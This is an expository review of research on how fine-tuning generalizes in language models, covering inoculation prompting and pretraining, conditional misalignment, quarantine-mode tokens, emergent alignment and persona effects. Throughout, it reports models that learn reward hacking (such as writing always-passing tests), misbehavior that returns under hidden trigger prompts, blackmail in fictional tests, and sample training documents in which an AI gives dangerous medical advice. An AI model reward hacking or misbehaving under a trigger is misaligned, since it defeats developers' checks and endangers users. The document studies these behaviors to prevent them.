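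A developer could make the good-but-hacking AI more probable instead of making the bad AI less probable. *Inoculation pretraining* is a proposal to do this by adding many documents about AIs that exploit flawed scoring in training, readily admit it, and never cheat or do anything else wrong once people are using them. Developers would still train the model not to hack, with the documents as a fallback in case that training fails.

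Suppose the documents raise the good-but-hacking AI's prior from 0.1% to 9.9%, at the good AI's expense. It is then as probable as the bad AI, and after many hacks the model is split about evenly between them. This is a large improvement on favoring the bad AI 99 to 1, but the documents also raise the chance of a hack at the start of training, averaged over the three characters, from 5.9% to 10.7%. A model that hacks earlier and more often may learn less from its tasks, and hacking may become a habit that persists in real use.

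### Asking for the hack

In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behavior during training and drop the request afterward. This changes the likelihoods but not the prior. In the running example, a developer who suspects that raters reward recommending useless antibiotics could tell the model during training to give patients whatever drug they ask for.

In the worked example, suppose the request raises the good AI's chance of hacking from 0.01 to 0.5. The products become

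$$0.90\times 0.5=0.45,\qquad 0.099\times 0.5=0.0495,\qquad 0.001\times 0.5=0.0005,$$

and their sum is 0.5. Dividing by it gives 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, exactly the probabilities before the hack. All three characters now predict the hack equally well, so it is no evidence about which of them the model is playing.

The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If the request raised the good AI's chance only to 0.4, each hack would still favor the bad AI by 5 to 4, and ten hacks would put it ahead. A long training run contains many more than ten. The protection could last longer than this suggests, because repeated examples of the same kind probably count for less than independent evidence. And if a good AI obeys the request more reliably than a bad one, each hack is evidence for the good AI.

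Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested it on two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers in capitalized Spanish, and the model answered unrelated questions the same way. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. So the prompt could suppress one trait and leave much of the other, even though every training answer had both.

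They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking and on unpopular tastes in art, all of which cause some emergent misalignment. Adding one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. When prompted without that sentence, the models still showed the narrow behavior from their training data, so the sentence had not simply stopped them from learning.

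The prompt's meaning made a large difference. For insecure code, a prompt that told the model its code often contained subtle errors worked. A similarly worded prompt about writing code, with no mention of errors, failed, and so did a meaningless string. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to speak Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers under the same prompt. The name worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit request for Spanish, although it could not have had this effect before the model learned who Bob was. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

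Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompt asked for code that would pass only that test, the model hacked less afterward and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four such prompts they tried, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, even though every training solution was a hack. The model had presumably learned from the bad examples to follow instructions and write valid code, without learning to cheat. Four prompts unrelated to hacking did much worse.

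Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which elicited more of the bad behavior before training usually gave better protection. In four of five cases the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The worked example predicts this, since a prompt that makes the good AI more likely to hack makes each hack weaker evidence about the AI's character. But the method was sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

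These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting in their production-style reinforcement learning, where the model was learning to hack from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that the prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

### A character or a context?

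These results have another possible explanation. A model that always sees a certain prompt when it misbehaves may learn to misbehave only when that prompt is there, which researchers call conditionalization. Removing the prompt at test time would then suppress the behavior, but the model would still have learned a bad character that the prompt triggers.

The fact that a prompt's meaning matters doesn't rule this out. A model told to be malicious already acts somewhat maliciously, so training can quickly strengthen the link between the prompt and the behavior, after which there is little pressure to change how the model behaves in general. A meaningless string has no such link to strengthen. Both readings therefore predict that relevant prompts will usually work best.

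Some of the results fit conditionalization better. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on Qwen-2-7B made it hack before training, yet they still protected it. It is hard to see how a prompt that didn't make hacking more likely could have explained the hacks away. But Wichers and colleagues point out that a base model hardly follows instructions, so it may have learned to follow the prompt during training. The result for artistic taste is also odd, because one training answer expressed a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which a request for malice doesn't obviously explain. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as malicious anyway.

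A later replication of seven inoculation experiments found that harmless prompt changes could have similar effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model on insecure code under its usual system prompt, which gives its name and maker, and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant". That switch alone reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases. Each paraphrase still asked for the bad behavior, so the innocent explanation was still available, but most of the protection disappeared for insecure code and reward hacking. The researchers ran each condition only once, on fairly small models, and could not tell how much of the original effect came from conditionalization.

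Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They took models that seemed safe and asked them the usual questions in a form that resembled the training data:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
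| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% when a user was bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching and similar purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% when the user was preparing class materials |

The last row weakens the apparent support for the persona account from the security-class experiment described earlier. In GPT-4.1, at least, some of the misalignment remained, and a prompt about preparing a class brought it out, even though the prompt stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The same test on GPT-4o found only 0.3% misalignment.

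Inoculation prompts can leave triggers of the same kind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained models on the biographical facts about Hitler, all in a distinctive format, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the ten models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character, although results varied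 greatly between training runs.

Misbehavior under the original inoculation prompt doesn't distinguish the two readings, since a good AI might obey that prompt. One experiment avoids this problem by telling the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. A model that had learned only to follow this instruction should give good answers to questions that aren't trivia. GPT-4.1 learned something worse than obedience. Under this prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the non-trivia questions after training on false answers it had written itself, and to 21.6% after training on another model's.

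Still, the drop from 21.6% to 11.6% somewhat supports the idea that an innocent explanation matters. When a model writes its own answers to a prompt, the prompt already makes those answers likely. Another model's answers contain more that the prompt doesn't account for, so more is left to be explained by a change in the character. Dubiński and colleagues found that, for two other models, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable to the model. Including reasoning in the training data also helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on false answers together with the reasoning that led to them, such as a note that the user wanted a wrong answer, its misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%. It was 6.3% without the reasoning, and 18.4% in an earlier experiment with answers from a model that hadn't reasoned at all.

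These differences may explain why inoculation prompting looks better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning than in most of the fine-tuning experiments. In the reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers under the inoculation prompt and reasoned before each one. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned on those, misalignment returned, especially on agentic tests. Reward hacking is also a milder fault than posing as Hitler, so the model may already have associated it less strongly with bad characters. But the figure of 75% to 90% comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much conditional misalignment remains in models inoculated during reinforcement learning.

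The persona account can accommodate conditional misalignment if the probability of each character depends on the prompt. The model would then assign high probability to a good Assistant in most conversations and to a bad one in conversations that resemble its bad training data. This makes the account less predictive, because a developer can no longer predict where each character will appear from how common it is in pretraining text. For the medical assistant, a patient who writes "just give me the drug I asked for" could bring back the behavior that the inoculation prompt was supposed to contain.

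### A tag with no earlier meaning

The two readings are hard to separate when a prompt is in ordinary English, because the words carry associations from pretraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a token the model had never seen. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by this token, and behave well otherwise. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI in quarantine mode recommends taking ibuprofen and waiting a few days. According to a note in the document, outside this mode the AI would immediately send the user for emergency care.

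The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky advice, with system prompts that contained the token, and tested it without the token. It gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in training and 17% of questions in a broader set of tests. For a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%, so the prompts alone did not explain the reduction. In some versions of the training data, the advice was also in German or Shakespearean English, and the model kept using those styles without the token. If it had tied everything it learned to the token, the styles should have disappeared along with the bad advice.

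But the content of the documents explains only part of the effect. The researchers made other documents in which quarantine mode caused the AI to talk constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or made no difference. These also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 percentage points on questions like those in training and 13 points on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 points for the documents about unsafe behavior. Much of the benefit on the broader tests may therefore come from teaching the model that a special mode exists, regardless of what the mode does.

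Misaligned behavior also appeared without the token. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode", misaligned answers rose to 51% and 37%, about as high as if the model had never read the documents. "Simulation mode" and "sandbox mode" had smaller effects. None of these phrases caused problems before the model was trained on risky advice.

Reinforcement learning gave a more favorable result. When the researchers rewarded the model only for dangerous advice, documents that covered several kinds of misbehavior kept misalignment near zero outside quarantine mode in every run. The documents about baking and the bridge did not, and inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But inoculation prompting did better when the researchers added a second task to the training. It also did better at suppressing risky advice in the fine-tuning experiments,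 even though the researchers used 64 paraphrases of the prompt. That last result is hard to reconcile with the replication in which paraphrases removed most of the protection. The number of paraphrases or the size of the model may explain the difference.

Adding more documents did not reliably help. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens and rose again by 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn the described misbehavior more readily than the condition attached to it. That would be a problem for inoculation pretraining too, because a model trained on many documents about good AIs that hack might learn mainly that AIs hack. The method also failed on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results at 550 billion.

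Varying the words and the meaning of a test prompt independently would help separate the readings further. If the inoculation prompt gives the model an innocent explanation, a test prompt that forbids the bad behavior should produce good conduct even if it shares many words with the training prompt. If the inoculation prompt is only a cue, shared words should bring the behavior back even when the meaning is reversed. The Hitler experiment supports the cue reading. The experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers supports the innocent explanation on this point, because a prompt with the opposite meaning brought out no misalignment. Repeating both tests after full reinforcement learning, with many paraphrases and several runs of each, would show which result is typical.

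The claim about rare characters needs a different experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues gave their model a tag as well as a character. To test the claim directly, researchers could add documents about good AIs that hack to a model's pretraining data, then reward the model for hacking on coding tasks, without using a tag or inoculation prompt. They would train a second model the same way, but with the same number of documents about hacking that reveal nothing about the AI's character. If the prior probability of a character decides which explanation a model learns, both models should learn to hack, but only the second should also start deceiving users.

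## Is broader generalization closer to what was intended?

The explanations that fit a training set differ in how broadly they extend the learned behavior, and broader generalization can seem like a good sign. A child who understands multiplication can work out 13 × 17, but one who has only memorized the multiplication table up to 12 can't. The arithmetic models that fail on longer numbers are like the child who memorized the table. If narrow learning is a kind of memorizing, a model that generalizes more broadly should be closer to what its developer meant.

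Broader generalization is closer to what was intended for arithmetic, because the developer wants correct answers for all numbers and the model can't generalize too far. But developers want most of the behaviors they teach an assistant to apply only in some situations, so these behaviors can generalize too narrowly or too broadly.

### Safety training that spreads

The best evidence that broader generalization is closer to what was intended comes from safety training. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests largely because their safety training had been too narrow. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while the tests involved tool use. When the researchers added tool definitions to the chat-style training tasks, misbehavior fell substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the tests,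 and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in several domains. Its behavior improved across a suite of more than 50 evaluations unlike the training data. Harmful prompts also had less effect on it than on a comparable model, though prompts could still steer it toward beneficial behavior.

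Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, controlled more exactly which harms the model saw in training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. They then wrote four constitutions: a consequentialist one that judged acts by their outcomes, a deontological one that judged them by duties and prohibitions, one based on virtue ethics, and one based on the idea that an AI should be subordinate to people. For each constitution, a larger model rewrote the unsafe model's answers to harmful requests to fit it. Each training set had 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

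In each narrow training set, the harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The researchers also removed any request that touched on one other kind of harm, so they could test the model on a kind it had never trained on. The ranges below cover the four constitutions.

| Harmful requests in training | Harmful answers, all categories | Chemical and biological | Misinformation |
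|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Harassment only | 18.5–35.8% | 31.9–44.3% (removed from training) | 9.3–51.9% |
| Illegal acts only | 9.5–19.4% | 4.8–14.3% | 13.3–28.9% (removed from training) |
| All kinds | 4.4–15.8% | 7.6–13.8% | 3.0–24.1% |

Del Pinal and colleagues call this broad improvement emergent alignment. A model that had only memorized how to refuse harassment would not have shown it. The behavior spread well beyond the training topic, to areas where a developer would want it.

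However, the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Half of the training answers were ordinary helpful ones, which makes blanket refusal unlikely, but the benchmark could not have shown whether the model was somewhat too cautious.

### Brevity with customers

The choice between Dalmatian, dog and animal shows that a broader generalization is not always closer to what was intended. If "fep" means dog, "animal" is a broader guess than "Dalmatian" but no closer to the meaning. Broadening the guess brings it closer to the intended concept only up to "dog", and broadening it further moves it away.

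Suppose a company trains a model to be brief with customers, and every training conversation has the same system prompt, written for the help desk of one furniture shop. The company wants the model to be brief with the customers of all its shops. It doesn't want brevity with everyone else who uses the model, such as the staff who draft reports with it. At least four explanations fit the training data:

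| What the model learned | Brief with other customers | Brief with everyone else | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief under that system prompt | 0% | 0% | 100 points |
| Be brief with all customers (intended) | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Be brief with everyone | 100% | 100% | 100 points |
| Be a curt character | 100% | 100% | 100 points, plus other faults |

The total error is the percentage of other customers with whom the model isn't brief plus the percentage of everyone else with whom it is. The narrowest explanation and the third have the same error, although the third is much broader. A curt character might also be impatient, or leave out a warning to save effort.

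Real models usually land between these cases. Suppose model A is brief with 40% of other customers and 5% of everyone else, and model B with 95% and 70%. Their errors are

$$\text{A: } (100-40)+5=65,\qquad \text{B: } (100-95)+70=75.$$

B is broader by any measure and follows the company's wishes with customers far better than A does, yet its total error is larger.

Weighting the two errors equally is a choice. If the company cares $w$ times as much about misplaced brevity as about missing brevity, the totals are $60+5w$ for A and $5+70w$ for B, so B is better whenever $w$ is below about 0.85. Someone who weights the errors by traffic would prefer B if customers made up more than about 54% of the conversations outside the training prompt. More breadth is therefore not automatically an improvement, and the arithmetic can't settle what the weights should be.

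It is also not always an error when a behavior spreads beyond the intended range. If training on good medical answers also makes a model more honest about a cashier's mistake, nobody has reason to object. But brevity with staff is an error, because the company wants to avoid it.

### When the developer wants a character

Sometimes a developer intends to train a character, and then the assistant persona is the explanation the model is meant to learn. A model that behaved well only in situations resembling its training data would fall short of that goal. Much of Anthropic's work on Claude has this goal, which is why the company welcomes broad generalization from training on advice about ethical dilemmas.

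Training meant to shape a model's character can still go wrong, because a narrow rule can teach the wrong character. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* considers a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where that isn't in the person's interest. Claude might conclude from this training that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. That trait could then appear in conversations on any topic.

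Del Pinal and colleagues found that their narrow safety training also taught a general outlook on ethics. They asked each model whether it would endorse statements typical of different ethical views, none of which resembled its training data, and Claude judged whether the answers agreed with each view:

| Training | Agrees with utilitarianism | Agrees with duty-based ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 61% | 63% |
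| Harassment, consequentialist constitution | 84% | 32% |
| Harassment, deontological constitution | 35% | 96% |
| Illegal acts, consequentialist constitution | 75% | 56% |
| Illegal acts, deontological constitution | 60% | 94% |

The two harassment models were trained on the same requests, and both learned to refuse most harmful requests, but one sounded like a utilitarian and the other like a follower of Kant. If the developer wanted only a model that declines to help with harassment and similar harms, both generalized further than intended, in opposite directions. The first model generalized as intended if the developer wanted a utilitarian adviser for a policy institute, an example the researchers give.

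Part of this effect may come from vocabulary. The larger model rewrote answers to fit a constitution, and the finished models use phrases such as "from a consequentialist perspective". Agreeing with a statement about duty is also easier than acting on it. The virtue-ethics constitution is not a useful test because the original model already agreed with 93% of the statements for that view. The results for the subordinate constitution were less clear.

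The study's results are also a reason to measure spread directly instead of inferring it from good results in training. The model with the virtue-ethics constitution was the safest of those trained on all kinds of harm, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment. On misinformation, the consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethics models did about equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist one did clearly worse than the other two after training on illegal acts alone. These comparisons come from one small model and two narrow topics, so they don't establish which ethical view generalizes best.

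### Breadth has several directions

A behavior can spread to new topics, new kinds of task, new contexts such as a different system prompt, or new traits, so breadth is not the single scale that the example has assumed so far. If one model gives bad advice on every topic but writes honest summaries, and another does every kind of task badly but only in medicine, neither has generalized more broadly than the other.

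In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied topic and kind of task independently. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), with 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one combination, then tested them on all 12.

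Misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across kinds of task. A model trained on bad medical tutoring was likely to be a bad tutor in finance and sports too, but less likely to write a harmful critique. The exception was advice and tutoring, which each spread strongly to the other, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The training task also affected the total spread more than the topic did. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rate of misaligned answers over the whole grid was 46% to 48% whichever topic the researchers trained on, but it ranged from 24% after training on summaries to 63% after training on tutoring.

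This might be partly because some prompts leave more room than others for a plausible but harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves room for one, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, and prompts with more room did produce more misaligned answers. A model could therefore have learned a general disposition to mislead people and still look harmless when it summarizes.

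Their synthetic experiments avoid this problem. The inputs are sequences of made-up items, a topic determines which items can follow which, and a task is a rule for choosing the items to output. Every rule has two versions, such as outputting the last item or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily label one version misaligned. They trained a small model from scratch, aligned it on all topics and tasks, and then fine-tuned it briefly on misaligned answers for a single topic and task. In one run, the rate of misaligned answers on the same task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. It rose by 59 to 78 points on a task with a similar rule and hardly at all on one with a very different rule.

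Misalignment spread further across topics in tasks the model had learned well than in tasks it had learned poorly. One explanation is that the model uses the same internal computation for a well-learned task whatever the topic, so changing it for one topic changes it for all. The trend was weaker when the researchers measured spread relative to how misaligned the model had become on the training topic, and it rests on only six tasks. If the trend holds for language models, developers should expect a fault to spread furthest in the skills the model has learned best.

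Askin and colleagues also varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. This made little difference for the easiest task, where the misaligned rate outside the training combination stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15%. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the training combination, so stronger learning alone does not explain the wider spread. This partly supports the idea that the prior affects breadth. But if a more probable alternative always spread further, the easiest task should have shown an effect too. The result also comes only from the synthetic setting, where the model has no characters to choose among.

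Fine-tuning can spread a trait, such as recklessness, to new topics more readily than it produces other traits, such as dishonesty. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice all became misaligned on a general benchmark, on average after 39% of the training. Stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of their performance on the training task. Only seven also became less truthful about common misconceptions. This happened late in training, and in four of six cases stopping early prevented it with little loss of performance on that task.

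How far a fault spreads also depends on the behavior itself. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, sycophancy spread further than unsafe advice, so a developer who has measured this for one fault can't assume that another will spread equally far.

### From one system prompt to all of them

The brevity example is mainly about context, since the company wants a behavior learned under one system prompt to appear under some others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of unwanted spread across system prompts, in which ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, one of several that users could select, tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but as goblins became more common under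 the prompt during training, they also became more common without it.

How widely the habit spread depends on the measure. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere, which makes the habit look narrow. But mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which makes it look broad, although the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI also found many goblins among the examples it used for the supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, so the spread may have come partly from later training on the model's own goblin-filled answers, and not only from the original reward.

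Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, argue that whether a behavior spreads beyond the prompt that taught it depends on the model's default persona, which it shows with no system prompt and which influences every other persona it adopts. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the default itself, so the behavior spreads, while a prompt that evokes a distant character leads to changes mostly in that character.

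To test this, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering users and reward hacking. For each behavior they trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an angel, a merchant and a cyborg. If $B(s;s_{\text{tr}})$ is how strongly a model trained under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ shows the behavior under prompt $s$, its narrowness is

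$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}})=B(s_{\text{tr}};s_{\text{tr}})-\frac{1}{|\mathcal S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S_{\text{off}}}B(s;s_{\text{tr}}),$$

where $\mathcal S_{\text{off}}$ contains the other test prompts, apart from any that ask for the behavior. A behavior that appears 80% of the time under the training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 70 points.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far the network's average internal activity under each prompt was from its activity with no system prompt. Greater distance tended to go with narrower generalization, with an average correlation across the four behaviors of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract uses "similarity" instead of distance, which would reverse the finding in its results.) These correlations leave roughly half to two thirds of the variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues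 recommend using distance only to compare training prompts, not to predict how far a behavior will spread.

Their other experiments tested whether changing the distance would change the spread. In one, they first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then again under other prompts. On average, the second stage alone produced goblins in 64% of answers under its own prompt and 0.4% under others. Under those other prompts, the first stage alone produced them in 46% of answers, and both stages together in 68%. So the second stage's effect spread to other prompts when it followed the first, although it barely spread by itself. Training on goblins first even cut the narrowness of flattery trained second, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

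In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a character's prompt exactly as it would with no prompt. This stage taught no target behavior. Later training under that character's prompt generalized more broadly in all nine cases they tried. For a competitive character, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

These results fit the idea of a shared persona, but they could also have a simpler explanation. A model that learns to respond the same way with and without a system prompt has learned to ignore that prompt, so whatever it learns next will also apply with or without it. Similarly, some Qwen models stopped following a language tag. The study's prompts also include a string of random characters, which doesn't describe a character at all, so the measured distance may reflect how unusual a prompt is more than the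 persona it describes.

Zhao and colleagues used their account to limit spread. While training under one prompt, they penalized any change in the model's responses under a reference prompt $s_{\text{ref}}$, for which they used no system prompt:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\big)\Big],$$

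where $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $f_\theta$ the model in training. They taught Qwen reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", and without the penalty it hacked 69% of the time under that prompt and 70% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 74% and 11%.

They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function that always passed. After ordinary training, the model hacked in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt, and in 54% when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and accuracy was about as high as with ordinary training. Inoculation prompting left the rate between 23% and 45%. A standard KL penalty on the training prompt also eliminated hacking, but accuracy then improved little.

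The model didn't hack under its training prompt either, so that success wasn't really a case of confining hacking to that prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty made hacks so rare that reinforcement learning seldom rewarded one. This is encouraging for preventing reward hacking, but the supervised experiments are better evidence about how broadly models generalize.

The same penalty could harm the furniture company. It limits how far the trained behavior spreads to other prompts in general, including those for the company's other shops, so it might turn a model like B into one like A. It might be better to train under several shops' prompts and use the staff's prompts as the reference. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but the formula doesn't require the reference to be an empty prompt.

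### Testing on both sides

A developer can't tell from the narrowness score alone whether a behavior has generalized as intended. Suppose models A and B are always brief under the training prompt, and half of the other test prompts are for customers. Then A has a narrowness of 77.5 points and B of 17.5, while a model that did exactly what the company wanted would score 50. But a model that was always brief with the original shop's customers and brief half the time with everyone else would also score 50.

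The company needs separate scores for situations where it wants brevity and situations where it doesn't. If it tests only on other customers, B scores higher, 95% to 40%, but if it tests only on everyone else, A scores higher than B, and a model that never learned to be brief would score higher than both. Safety benchmarks that contain only harmful requests have the same gap, which a matching set of harmless requests that sound alarming would fill.

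Since breadth has several directions, the company should look on both sides in each:

| Direction | Should carry over | Should not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A customer asks about a refund instead of a delivery | A customer reports that a gas heater is leaking |
| Kind of task | A customer wants two sofas compared | A manager wants a full report on the week's complaints |
| Context | The system prompt of another shop's help desk | The system prompt of a tool that trains new staff |
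| Trait | Short sentences | Irritation, or a missing safety warning |

Writing such tests also forces a developer to decide what it intended. The person with the leaking heater is a customer, so if the company wants that person to get a full answer, its intended level was not quite "all customers".

Comparisons between models are fair only if the models learned the behavior about equally well in training. As in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, a behavior that spreads less to new situations has usually just been learned less well, unless the developer changes which part of the network learns, for example by training only later layers. If a lower learning rate makes the model less brief with staff, the company should check whether the model has also become less brief with the customers in its training data.

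Some of the cases that should not carry over need to look like the training data. Prompts of that kind exposed hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. For the company, a manager would ask for the weekly report through the customer chat window, under the original shop's system prompt.
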